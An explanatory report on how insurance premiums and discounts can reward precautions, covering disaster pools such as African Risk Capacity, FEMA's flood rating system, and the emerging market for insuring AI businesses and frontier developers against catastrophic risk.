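Barriers at one of two towers save that tower's insurer $80,000 a year, so the insurer could offer a discount of that size. If the barriers cost $50,000 a year, the owner would gain by installing them. But they prevent only $20,000 of expected losses overall, because the other $60,000 shifts to the second tower. An insurer that covered both towers would offer a discount of at most $20,000. Lojack, the stolen-car transmitter, has the opposite effect, because it also protects cars without one.

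If a study compared protected buildings with unprotected ones, attacks that the barriers had only diverted elsewhere would look like evidence that the barriers worked. Precautions that limit damage, such as shatterproof glass, are less likely to divert attacks, because attackers may not notice them.

### Two kinds of insurer in a pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was another rare catastrophe for insurers, and it affected parts of the industry very differently. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic. They use records of past epidemics and models of how diseases spread to estimate how many additional customers might die, and the European Union's capital rules require insurers to allow for pandemics. According to Trout, they came through COVID-19 fairly well. It helped that the disease mainly killed older people, who tend to have less life insurance than working parents. A pandemic that killed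 mostly young adults would be harder for life insurers to withstand.

Business-interruption insurers, which replace income that a firm loses when it cannot operate, suffered heavy losses. They had not foreseen long lockdowns and the resulting supply problems. Trout again describes this as an unknown unknown, but many of these insurers had considered pandemics and believed their policies excluded pandemic losses. Courts then ruled against some insurers because the policy wording was unclear.

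Life insurers could also model their claims more easily. A life policy pays a fixed sum when someone dies, so an insurer can estimate claims largely from the expected number of deaths. A business-interruption claim could depend on how long a government kept restaurants closed and how a judge later interpreted the policy, so an insurer could have predicted the spread of the virus correctly and still badly misjudged what it would owe.

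## Disaster insurance for governments and the plans it requires

Governments can avoid arguments over what a disaster cost by buying index-based, or parametric, insurance, which pays according to a measurement such as rainfall or wind speed. Countries often buy it from a sovereign risk pool, an insurer they set up together. Disasters rarely hit every member in the same year, so the pool needs less capital than its members would need separately.

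Suppose a government buys drought insurance that pays when a computer model estimates, from rainfall data, that helping people will cost more than $20 million. The policy pays 25% of the estimated cost above $20 million, up to a maximum payout of $10 million. If the model's estimate is $40 million, the government gets $5 million, whether the real cost turns out to be $15 million or $80 million.

This removes most of the moral hazard. If better wells cut the real cost of that drought by $3 million, the payout stays at $5 million and the government keeps the whole saving. Under a policy that paid 25% of the real cost, the wells would have reduced the payout by $750,000. The government therefore has a full incentive to prepare under the index, even though the pool neither checks its precautions nor adjusts its premium for them. A government that expects foreign aid after a disaster may still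 prepare too little.

The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the index won't match the real losses. A country may then get nothing after a disaster, or get a payout when no disaster occurred.

### The drought that the model missed

African Risk Capacity (ARC), a pool the African Union set up in 2012, has the best-documented failure of this kind. Its model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall data to estimate harvests, the number of people a drought will affect and the cost of helping them. Malawi paid $4.7 million to insure its 2015–16 growing season, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*. The government declared an emergency in April 2016, with 6.7 million people short of food. The policy paid nothing because the model estimated that the drought had affected few people.

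ARC investigated and found that the model assumed farmers were planting maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, when many had switched to a 90-day variety, according to Intelligent Insurer's *African Risk to pay-out $8m for drought after risk model is recalibrated*. The slower-growing maize survived the drought, VOA reports. In November, ARC agreed to pay about $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the emergency began, and came to about $1.20 for each person short of food.

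ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience* calls the policy "an experiment that failed Malawi" and blames defects in the model, the data and the process. ARC rejected those findings and said it had worked closely with Malawian experts to set up the model. That is a fair defense against the charge of carelessness, but it also means that both ARC's experts and Malawi's missed a change in what farmers were planting.

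ARC's decision to pay helped Malawi but weakened part of the reason for using an index. If governments can reopen results they dislike, payouts again depend on negotiating over the damage, which takes time. Oxford Policy Management (2025), a consultancy that evaluates ARC for the British government, found that drought payouts from 2020 to 2023 took a median of 116 days from the end of the season, compared with ARC's target of 30. Excluding countries where the model's estimates did not match the real losses, the median was 68 days. Malawi has since received a larger payout, of $11.2 million, for the 2024 drought.

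### A plan before a policy

African Risk Capacity (ARC) also requires governments to plan how they would spend a payout. Under its *Criteria for Granting Certificates of Good Standing* (2016), a country cannot buy cover until ARC's board has approved its plan. A subcommittee of the board reviews each plan, and the board can approve some activities and reject others. The country may spend a payout only on the approved activities and must submit an updated plan every two years.

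When a payout looks likely, the country must write a second, more detailed plan for the disaster at hand before it can receive the money. If the country breaks ARC's rules on using the payout, the board can withdraw the country's certificate, which stops it from buying more insurance. Any payout due under a policy still in force then goes into an escrow account.

These are conditions of entry, so a government with an excellent plan gets the same result as one whose plan only just passes. A risk-rated premium would not distinguish between them either. A better plan may get help to people faster, but it doesn't affect rainfall, so it doesn't reduce what the pool expects to pay. A discount for good planning would therefore be a subsidy from other members or donors. Preparation could lower a risk-rated premium only by changing the model's results, for example by reducing the number of people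 classed as vulnerable to drought.

The Caribbean's pool, CCRIF, started in 2007 and covers hurricanes and earthquakes, among other disasters. It has generally let governments decide how to use a payout without an approved plan, and it aims to pay within 14 days. ARC's two completed cyclone payments in the evaluation took 25 and 71 days. ARC's stricter conditions may be part of the reason its payments took longer, but two payments are too few to tell.

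Donors pay part of the premium for some ARC members. Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024), in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, credit these subsidies with much of the pool's growth. A subsidy's effect on the price signal depends on its form. Suppose a country pays $4 million a year and would pay $3 million if fewer of its people depended on rain-fed crops. If a donor covers half of any premium, the country saves only $500,000 a year by becoming less exposed. A fixed grant of $2 million initially costs the donor the same but lets the country keep the full $1 million saving. Either kind of subsidy may also improve preparedness by helping governments join the pool, which requires them to write a plan.

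### Whether governments followed their plans

Ward and colleagues reviewed the plans behind 19 payouts to 11 countries between 2020 and 2023, and closely studied five of the responses, in Madagascar, Malawi and Mauritania. The plans were moderately good on average. But in more than a third of the detailed plans, it was clear when the country submitted them that the money would not have its intended effect, for instance because the schedule had slipped into the period of ordinary aid.

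In the five responses, governments and their partners mostly carried out the activities they had planned, but generally a month to more than a year and a half late. In two responses, local people disputed who should get help, and officials departed from the plan. Only one response brought help sooner than ordinary aid, by a month.

Early help matters because hungry families sell their animals and household goods, which leaves them poorer after the drought ends. In three of the four responses where Ward and colleagues could assess this, people had already done so by the time help arrived. The exception was in Mauritania, where help came through the World Food Programme, a United Nations agency with its own ARC policy, rather than the government.

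Approval of the second required plan was one of the two largest sources of delay before payment, and Ward and colleagues suggest that ARC consider dropping it for cyclones. After payment, governments were slow to release funds and buy food, and out-of-date lists of poor households made it harder to find the right people. A reviewer can judge a plan sensible without learning whether the ministry could carry it out within weeks.

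ARC also had little basis for punishing countries that ignored their plans. Its guidelines call for monthly progress updates, a final report and an independent evaluation, but the evaluators had no such documents for most of the payouts.

The evaluation has no comparison group of uninsured countries, so it cannot measure how much ARC improved planning. All three case-study countries had disaster policies before they joined, and the World Bank and others were also helping them. Ward and colleagues still credit ARC with a significant contribution to coordination and response planning. That is plausible because a country had to produce a plan to get cover, but the benefit to households was much smaller.

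### Discounts for American towns that prepare for floods

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the National Flood Insurance Program, which insures homes and small businesses. Under its Community Rating System, residents pay lower premiums if their town takes more precautions against floods than federal rules require. About 1,700 of the program's 22,300 communities have a rating, according to CEPR's *Protect the National Flood Insurance Program’s Community Rating System*.

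A town collects points for its precautions. In high-risk areas, every 500 points takes another 5% off residents' premiums, up to 45% for 4,500 points. This is practice rating for a whole town, and a town can earn points in very different ways. Sadiq and Noonan (2015), in *Local capacity and resilience to flooding*, give the scoring from FEMA's 2013 manual, which includes these activities:

| Activity | Most points available | Communities earning any |
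|---|---|---|
| Telling residents about floods (outreach) | 360 | 90% |
| Keeping land free of buildings | 2,020 | 68% |
| Buying or moving buildings at risk | 1,900 | 23% |
| Flood protection | 1,600 | 11% |

Because the discount rises in steps, a town that cares about it has reason to stop just past a threshold. Suppose a town has 1,480 points and 2,000 policies in high-risk areas at $1,000 each. Another 20 points, which may be easiest to earn with a leaflet, would save its residents $100,000 a year. The next 480 would save them nothing more, even if the measures that earned them prevented far more damage.

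Sadiq and Noonan tested this by comparing towns just above and just below the thresholds, and found that some do respond strategically. Those that did so for the smaller discounts tended to have lower flood risk, cheaper property and more information-based activities. Those that did so for the larger discounts had more expensive property, so their residents probably had more to gain.

This is some of the better evidence that a premium can change what the insured does, because it is based on precautions rather than claims. It is much weaker evidence that premiums improve safety, because the towns that responded to small discounts had less flooding to prevent and earned many of their points by providing information.

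### The effect on flood losses

In *Federal incentives for community-level climate adaptation*, Gourevitch and Pinter (2023) studied flood insurance claims across the country from 1998 to 2020. Towns in the rating system had lower claims, roughly in proportion to their discount. Measures that directly reduce flood damage were associated with claims 20% to 30% lower. In a preliminary version (2022), they found that many other activities had no visible effect or were even associated with higher claims. Claims can rise even when an activity succeeds, since a campaign that persuades more people to buy insurance will produce more claims.

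Over the whole period, they estimate that the system prevented $11.4 billion of damage, while the discounts came to $12.1 billion. They call this close match an endorsement. But FEMA funds the discounts by charging other policyholders more, so the discounts are not the system's true cost. To judge whether the precautions were worthwhile, one would compare the damage prevented with what towns spent on preventing it. The totals also combine very uneven years. In the paper's preliminary version, the discounts exceeded the benefits in all but five years, and those five included the years of Hurricanes Katrina, Sandy and Harvey.

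Other studies are less favorable. In Alabama and Mississippi, Frimpong, Petrolia and colleagues (2020) found lower claims only in towns that had earned a 25% discount, and Gourevitch and Pinter put that reduction in claims at about 6%. Towns in the rating system also tend to be larger, richer and better educated than other towns, so they might have lost less anyway. To account for this, Cano Pecharroman (2023), in *Assessing community flood adaptation capacity to reduce flood losses*, matched towns that joined to similar towns that had not, compared how their losses changed, and found mixed evidence that joining reduced losses.

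Interviews in Rhode Island by Jon Nelson, then a graduate student at Brown University, suggest why. He found that the discounts did not persuade town planners to join, and that residents did not lobby for the discounts because they didn't know about them. Having enough staff for the paperwork mattered most, according to Scientific American's *Cities ‘Game’ Federal Program Meant to Reduce Flood Risk* (2021). Nelson concluded that the system mostly rewards towns for what they have already done. The evidence comes from one small state, and a few planners did say that the threat of losing the discount helped them turn down developers who wanted to build on floodplains.

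The town's government pays for most of the precautions, but residents get the insurance discount, so a mayor gains only if voters notice. Gourevitch and Pinter suggest giving the money to local governments instead and requiring them to spend it on flood protection. That would also avoid a second problem they raise, that cheaper insurance encourages people to build where it floods.

A discount that goes to residents is also hard to take away. In 2024, FEMA told Lee County, Florida, and four of its municipalities that they would lose their 25% discount. Cape Coral Breeze's *Officials welcome FEMA's decision to 'pause' action impacting flood insurance discounts* (2024) reports that FEMA paused the decision for 30 days about a week later. Withdrawing the discount would have raised premiums for residents who had no part in what their local governments had done wrong.

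In early 2026, the Association of State Floodplain Managers said that FEMA had canceled the contract for running the rating system. FEMA denied that it planned a pause. But in May, another Florida county was still waiting for an upgrade that would raise its residents' discount from 15% to 20% (Dickey, 2026, *Lake County appeals to lawmakers regarding flood insurance premium discounts*). By July, FEMA was announcing upgrades again, including one for Lewes, Delaware. Before a town spends money on drainage, it has to trust that the discount will still exist when the work is finished.

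A federal review council has recommended moving some policies to private insurers. CEPR objects that private insurers generally ignore a town's rating and price each property with their own models. Those models may account for a levee or a cleared drainage channel, so insurers could reward precautions that reduce damage more accurately than FEMA does with its points. But a private insurer has less reason to reward a town's precautions when most of the benefit goes to other insurers' customers.

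## What cover AI developers can buy today

In 2026 many American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from their ordinary business policies. A smaller group sells new policies written for AI. Insurers have much less evidence about AI risks than about floods, for which a private insurer can use models built on decades of storms to estimate how much a levee reduces losses.

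Nearly all of this concerns businesses that use AI, such as a law firm that drafts documents with a chatbot or a bank that screens loan applications. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, negotiate their insurance privately, and outsiders know little about what it costs or what insurers ask for in return.

### Policies that never mention AI

Insurers wrote most of their standard business policies before generative AI came into wide use, so whether a policy covers an AI loss can depend on how a lawyer classifies the loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an invented citation in a legal brief may look like professional negligence, a corrupted data source like a cyber intrusion, and a faked video of an executive like fraud. It calls this exposure "silent" because the policy neither explicitly covers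 nor excludes such losses. Property insurers had the same problem when the NotPetya cyberattack struck.

Silent cover does little for safety because an insurer that hasn't considered AI cannot charge less to a customer that uses it carefully. The losses are also spread across several of the insurer's departments, and Trout and colleagues argue that insurers learn about AI risk more easily when one team is responsible for it.

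### The spread of exclusions

The Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered three exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026) describes in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a firm's products or finished work. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own broader exclusions, including one for any use, deployment or development of AI.

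These exclusions would matter little to a plumber, but for a company whose main product is a generative model, the broadest ISO exclusion would remove much of the reason to buy general liability insurance.

More than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington research organization. The report cites an April article in The Information, a technology news site, which found that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Litigation is one reason for the filings. Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance, counted a 978% rise in American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025, though the number in 2021 must have been very small.

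Approval lets an insurer exclude AI but does not show how many customers have lost cover. An insurance disputes lawyer told Jergler that insurers will probably start using the exclusions soon. CSIS warns that in the worst case, a lack of insurance could halt the AI boom. That seems unlikely while many older policies may still pay and specialist insurers are adding cover. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects customers to buy back the cover that the exclusions remove.

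As in cyber insurance, an exclusion can make a firm more careful. But an insurer that pays no AI claims has no reason to inspect a customer's AI systems, and it collects none of the data it would need to price AI risks later.

### Policies written for AI

Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, is the oldest of the specialist products. A company that sells an AI tool promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re pays if the tool falls short. Suppose a vendor guarantees that a loan-screening tool will err in no more than 3% of cases. If the insurer tests it on 10,000 past applications and finds an error rate of 2%, the true rate on similar applications is very likely between 1.7% and 2.3%. The main remaining danger is drift, where new applications stop resembling the old ones and the tool gets worse.

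An insurer can price this kind of risk, as car insurers can price braking, because it can observe the behavior thousands of times before anyone makes a claim. CSIS reports that Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance.

Other policies pay when an AI system harms someone or gives a customer bad information. Leung and colleagues list these among them:

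| Product | Highest reported limit | Started |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla's AI liability policy | $25 million | April 2025 |
| AIUC's policy for AI agents | $50 million | July 2025 |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, ties its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Beazley, a specialist insurer in the Lloyd's market, asks applicants structured questions about how they manage AI and makes the answers a condition of cover. CFC, another specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026.

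Unless a better audit result also lowers the premium, a firm that has passed has no further reason to improve.

The commercial arrangement may weaken the audit too. AIUC, Armilla, Testudo and Vouch are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers bear most or all of the losses. An agent that earns a commission on each sale has some reason to let a doubtful customer pass the audit. This incentive is limited because the insurers can withdraw and many such agents receive a share of the profits. But the insurers would need claims to tell a lenient audit from a strict one, and the liability policies are less than two years old.

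Vendors may also seek certification mainly to impress their customers. Armilla sells a product warranty that helps vendors stand out when they pitch to large companies. If a vendor fixes its software to get certified and win a contract, certification has improved safety, but the premium may not have contributed.

### Which dangers the policies cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions, which gives 1,430 combinations. Three people coded each combination from public materials, marking 243 as covered, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. For the other 969, the product was irrelevant or had no clear public position.

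| Danger | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Infringing copyright or other intellectual property | Nine products claim to cover it |
| False statements by an AI system ("hallucination") | Eight products claim to cover it |
| Tampering with a model's data | Eight products claim to cover it |
| Staff using AI tools without permission | No product claims to cover it, and several exclude it |
| An agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out | Unclear under AI policies and ordinary cyber policies |
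| A company exaggerating what its AI can do | Mostly excluded or not mentioned |
| Failure of one model that many businesses rely on | No product covers the combined loss |

Insurers claimed to cover the danger in 53% of the cases where they took a position. This figure overstates how much they cover. Leung and colleagues counted a danger as covered if a product's marketing named it, regardless of the contract, and they describe their result as an upper limit. Four products account for 137 of the 243 combinations of product and danger counted as covered. The researchers also gave a start-up's policy the same weight as an exclusion that any American insurer can adopt. They counted the ISO exclusions as applying to only three dangers, although a broad reading of the wording would exclude many more.

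The last row of the table matters most for developers. Thousands of businesses may build on the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims in a week. Each business might be able to claim under its own policy, but insurers would face all their customers' claims at once, much as cyber insurers would if a big cloud provider failed. Leung and colleagues consider this the only really new insurance problem among the 55 threats. Most of those threats come from catalogs of weaknesses in AI software, so the survey is a much better guide to the position of businesses that deploy AI than to that of companies that train frontier models.

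### What OpenAI has bought

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, an insurance broker, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. The newspaper's sources agreed that the cover was far less than OpenAI might owe in the lawsuits it faced.

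Even $300 million is six times AIUC's highest limit. Brokers usually arrange that much cover by splitting it into layers among several insurers. Trout's industry contacts said that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get more attention from insurers, and OpenAI's policy would qualify if the higher figure is right. But an insurer with a $25 million layer can lose at most that amount, so it has limited reason to spend heavily on studying how OpenAI trains and tests its models.

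If OpenAI owed $1.5 billion and all $300 million of its cover applied, it would still pay 80% of the bill. Cover this small creates little moral hazard for very large losses. It also gives the insurers little stake in preventing a catastrophe, since a $100 billion disaster would cost them the same as a $300 million one.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers "don't yet have enough capacity" for companies that provide models. He said insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that caused many customers losses at once.

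OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, which would mean setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Malik's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits* summarizes the same report, which also mentioned a captive insurer owned by OpenAI. Without reinsurance, neither self-insurance nor a captive would put an outside insurer's money at risk.

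### Anthropic's settlement and its prospectus

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had obtained from pirate libraries. It is unclear how much of this, if any, insurers paid. CSIS describes Anthropic as paying from its own balance sheet, while Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) confirms from the company's prospectus that insurance did not pay the full amount.

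Copyright infringement is one of the risks that AI insurers most often say they cover, but Anthropic's copyright settlement, its largest known payout, was 30 times the largest limit in the specialist market. The settlement also shows a weakness in using a developer's past losses to judge its safety. Experience rating would have raised Anthropic's premium because of how it acquired books, even though an insurer can learn almost nothing from that about whether its models could help someone build a weapon.

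Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the American securities regulator on October 26. In it, the company says advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). After a catastrophe, it adds, a single insurer or even the whole industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (summarized in EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

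Companies have good reason to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over any they leave out. The warning is therefore poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence of what insurance Anthropic can get, since the company knows what cover it has and what its brokers could find. The warning also fits what Kalinich said a year earlier.

Anthropic is far from judgment-proof against ordinary lawsuits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, so the copyright settlement came to little more than 1% of its reserves. But it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and people harmed in a catastrophe might have to compete with its suppliers for whatever money was left. Sellers adds that Anthropic has promised to pay for some other parties' losses with no upper limit.

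### Whether any policy rewards a safer developer

None of the 26 products and exclusions in the May survey appears to price a frontier developer's cover according to the developer's safety practices. The closest may be the cyber cover for businesses that develop their own generative models, which Axa XL launched in 2024, according to S&P Global. But building a model for one's own business is very different from training the most capable models, and cyber cover need not depend on whether a model is dangerous.

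A private policy could still have a risk-rated premium. Underwriters may have asked OpenAI about its security and adjusted its premium based on the answers, as nuclear underwriters do after an inspection. If so, rival developers can't see which practices lowered the premium, so they don't know which to copy.

Insurers could also reward safer developers indirectly, by charging businesses less when they use a safer model. Developers would then gain customers by improving their tests and safeguards. Insurers would need to know which models cause fewer losses, but the specialist policies are too new to have produced many claims. CSIS also notes that developers' contracts usually cap what they owe business customers. An insurer that had paid a thousand of those customers after a bad model update could therefore recover little of the money from the developer.

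## Whether an AI developer's catastrophic risk can be priced

Catastrophe insurance for frontier AI developers would have only a handful of possible customers and might never lead to a claim. Insurers therefore couldn't expect to learn from claims, as they can when they cover thousands of businesses that use AI, and would have to set the price from other evidence.

Suppose an insurer wrote a policy with a $2 billion limit, roughly the amount Trout suggests governments require from the few companies at the frontier. To price it, the insurer would define the event, estimate how often it happens and what a claim would cost, add the loading, and adjust the premium for the developer's own practices. The arithmetic is simple, but insurers have almost no data on how often such catastrophes happen or which practices prevent them. The loading would probably make up most of the price.

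### Defining the event

Insurers use "catastrophe" for rare events that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while people in AI policy often mean something much larger. Trout and colleagues call losses above about $50 billion "societal-scale" and expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for them. Trout's $2 billion policy would pay the first part of such a loss. The policy could not include insurers' usual exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or widespread failures of AI agents.

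A liability policy pays only what the developer legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law holds them liable. Responsibility can also be hard to prove. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a criminal who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write an attack. The victim and its insurer may never learn that AI played a part.

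The underwriter therefore has to estimate both the chance of a disaster and the chance that a court would blame the developer for it. If only half of all disasters led to a judgment against the developer, expected claims would be half as large as if all of them did. Trout proposes reducing this uncertainty by making developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault.

A policy could avoid this problem by paying out when a measurement passes a threshold, as drought insurance does. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) gives the example of an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. But such a policy might pay out after a harmless incident and not after an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. Reti and Weil suggest a compromise in which money goes into escrow when the threshold is passed and is released after a court rules on liability.

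### Estimating how often it happens

There is no public record of an AI disaster on this scale, but a clean record is weak evidence of low risk when the event is rare. Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing one every year, the probability of such a record would still be 82%. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the probability would be 99.8%, so the record hardly helps an underwriter decide which of the two rates is closer to the truth.

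Trout replies that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that an insurer can stress-test an AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant. This is a good answer for common failures, since ten thousand trials are enough to measure a 2% error rate closely. But rare failures would take far more trials to measure. If people made a million dangerous requests of a model each year, and a single wrong answer could cause a catastrophe, the model could fail only once in 10 billion requests to keep catastrophes to one in 10,000 years. Testers would need about 30 billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of that rate. Most wrong answers would not lead to disaster, because an attacker also needs skill and materials, so the model could fail somewhat more often and still meet the target. But calculating the acceptable failure rate would then require the probability that a wrong answer leads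 to catastrophe, which no one has measured.

An underwriter could instead divide the path to disaster into steps, as terrorism modelers do. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a capable group seeks a model's help with a biological weapon, a 10% chance that it gets past the safeguards, a 10% chance that the attack then succeeds, and a 50% chance that a court holds the developer liable. Multiplying these gives an annual chance of 1 in 2,000. If the first three figures should each be twice as high, the chance is 1 in 250, and if they should each be half as high, it is 1 in 16,000. It is therefore reasonable to think an underwriter might face a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

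These estimates would also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, or eightfold over a one-year policy. The risk may not grow at the same rate, but the insurer could end the year covering much more capable models than the ones it tested.

Trout and colleagues also report an encouraging trend. Recorded AI incidents fell by about 80% relative to usage from 2023 to 2025, although they warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But an insurer's payouts depend on the total number of incidents, which roughly doubled each year because usage grew faster than the incident rate fell. The most serious incidents also appear to have become more costly.

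### Estimating the loss up to the limit

CSIS reports that AI losses so far have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. The settlement was about pirated books, so the range partly reflects different risks, although CSIS attributes all the losses to systems that confidently generate false content.

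The policy limit removes much of this uncertainty. Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage in the tens of billions of dollars and the American cost of COVID-19 at about $16 trillion. If a developer were liable for anything close to either amount, the insurer would pay the full $2 billion limit. The underwriter can therefore assume a full payout and concentrate on how likely it is.

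### Adding the loading

| Yearly chance of a full payout | Expected loss | Saving if the risk halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 100 | $20 million | $10 million |

The likely premium is much higher than any of these expected losses. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for about 6% to 10% of the limit, and that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million, though an insurer willing to sell that much might charge more. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, and the average American site with one reactor paid about 0.2% for nuclear liability cover in 2019.

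Most of the premium for a catastrophic risk could be the cost of capital rather than expected losses. Suppose an insurer charges $200 million for $2 billion of cover, and investors put up the other $1.8 billion needed for a full payout. Leaving aside expenses and interest, the investors earn an average of 10% a year if the annual chance of a full payout is 1 in 100, and 11.1% if it is 1 in 10,000. Both are plausible returns for such an unusual risk, so a quote of 10% of the limit is very weak evidence of how likely the insurer thinks a catastrophe is.

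An insurer could charge less to cover an AI catastrophe if the capital backing that cover also backed unrelated risks, such as earthquakes. The reduction would be smaller if the catastrophe also caused claims under the insurer's cyber and property policies, or lowered the value of technology shares it owned.

If a developer halves its risk, the insurer saves only $0.1 million to $10 million in expected claims, which is at most about 8% of the premium, but it still needs enough capital to pay $2 billion. A larger credit would make sense only if the developer's efforts also persuaded investors to accept a lower return. A return of 8% instead of 10% would save about $36 million a year. A developer might therefore save more by giving the insurer convincing evidence about its risk than by reducing the risk.

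### Catastrophe bonds tied to a safety index

Reti and Weil propose a different source of capital. Under their plan, a developer would set up a separate company to sell catastrophe bonds and hold the investors' money. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon, much like a premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would help pay for the damage.

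Part of the coupon would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. Organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, could supply much of the evidence. Developers would have to publish risk measures and accept outside audits before investors would buy the bonds.

In their article for AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil assume an expected annual loss of 2% of the money invested. They add four to six times that amount to attract investors, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

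Their formula makes safety far more valuable than the insurance example does. Halving the expected loss to 1% would halve the coupon to between 5% and 7%. On $2 billion of cover, that would save the developer $100 million to $140 million a year, at least ten times the largest saving in the table. Most of this saving comes from the assumption that the extra return investors demand falls in proportion to the estimated risk. But investors demand it partly because they don't trust the estimate, so a better index score would not halve the extra return unless they had good reason to think the index predicts catastrophes.

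Investors might also lose money on catastrophe bonds just as their AI shares collapsed. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but investors would want a higher coupon to pay for that protection. Trout and colleagues add that someone would still have to assess each developer, which is costly, and that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

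Reti and Weil argue that if the bonds failed to sell at a plausible price, this would suggest that catastrophe is more likely than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because the product was unfamiliar, or because they knew much less about the risk than the developers did.

### The GovAI plan for pricing AI agents

The most detailed plan for adjusting premiums comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Trout and colleagues published with GovAI, a research organization. It offers this formula:

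*Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)*

The first three terms give the expected loss. Exposure is ideally measured by how much the customer uses AI. The next two terms adjust for the system's design and safeguards, and for the industry that uses it. The accumulation term adds a charge for failures that would affect many customers at once.

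Suppose a company's AI agent handles 2 million tasks a year, one in 100,000 goes wrong, and the average failure costs $50,000. The expected loss is $1 million. If the insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.25 for a risky industry and 1.2 for accumulation, and wants a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $1.33 million. Without the credit for safeguards, it would be $1.67 million.

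Until insurers have enough claims data, Trout and colleagues would estimate these terms from tests. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the system, suggests how bad a failure could be. Because both examine the current system, they can be more useful than past claims when the technology changes quickly. They can also distinguish two products built on the same model.

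This is a sensible way to price an agent that makes thousands of small mistakes. For a catastrophe, the probability would be a guess, and the accumulation charge might make up most of the premium. Since the formula multiplies all the terms together, a 25% credit for safeguards would also take 25% off that charge. On a $200 million premium, the credit would be worth $50 million, while halving the risk would reduce expected claims by at most $10 million. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear insurers, whose engineering reports have changed premiums by up to about 40%, and to cyber discounts of up to 25%. The earlier evidence on cyber discounts showed that an insurer can offer a large credit without knowing whether it matches the reduction in losses.

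Most of the plan concerns businesses that build on frontier models, and its discussion of model developers' own catastrophic risk is preliminary. It advises insurers to exclude losses caused by a model provider's failure for now, because one failure could affect so many customers. Its aim of selling policies with limits in the billions by 2030 therefore should not be read as a forecast that developers will be able to insure against catastrophe by then.

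### Audits and security

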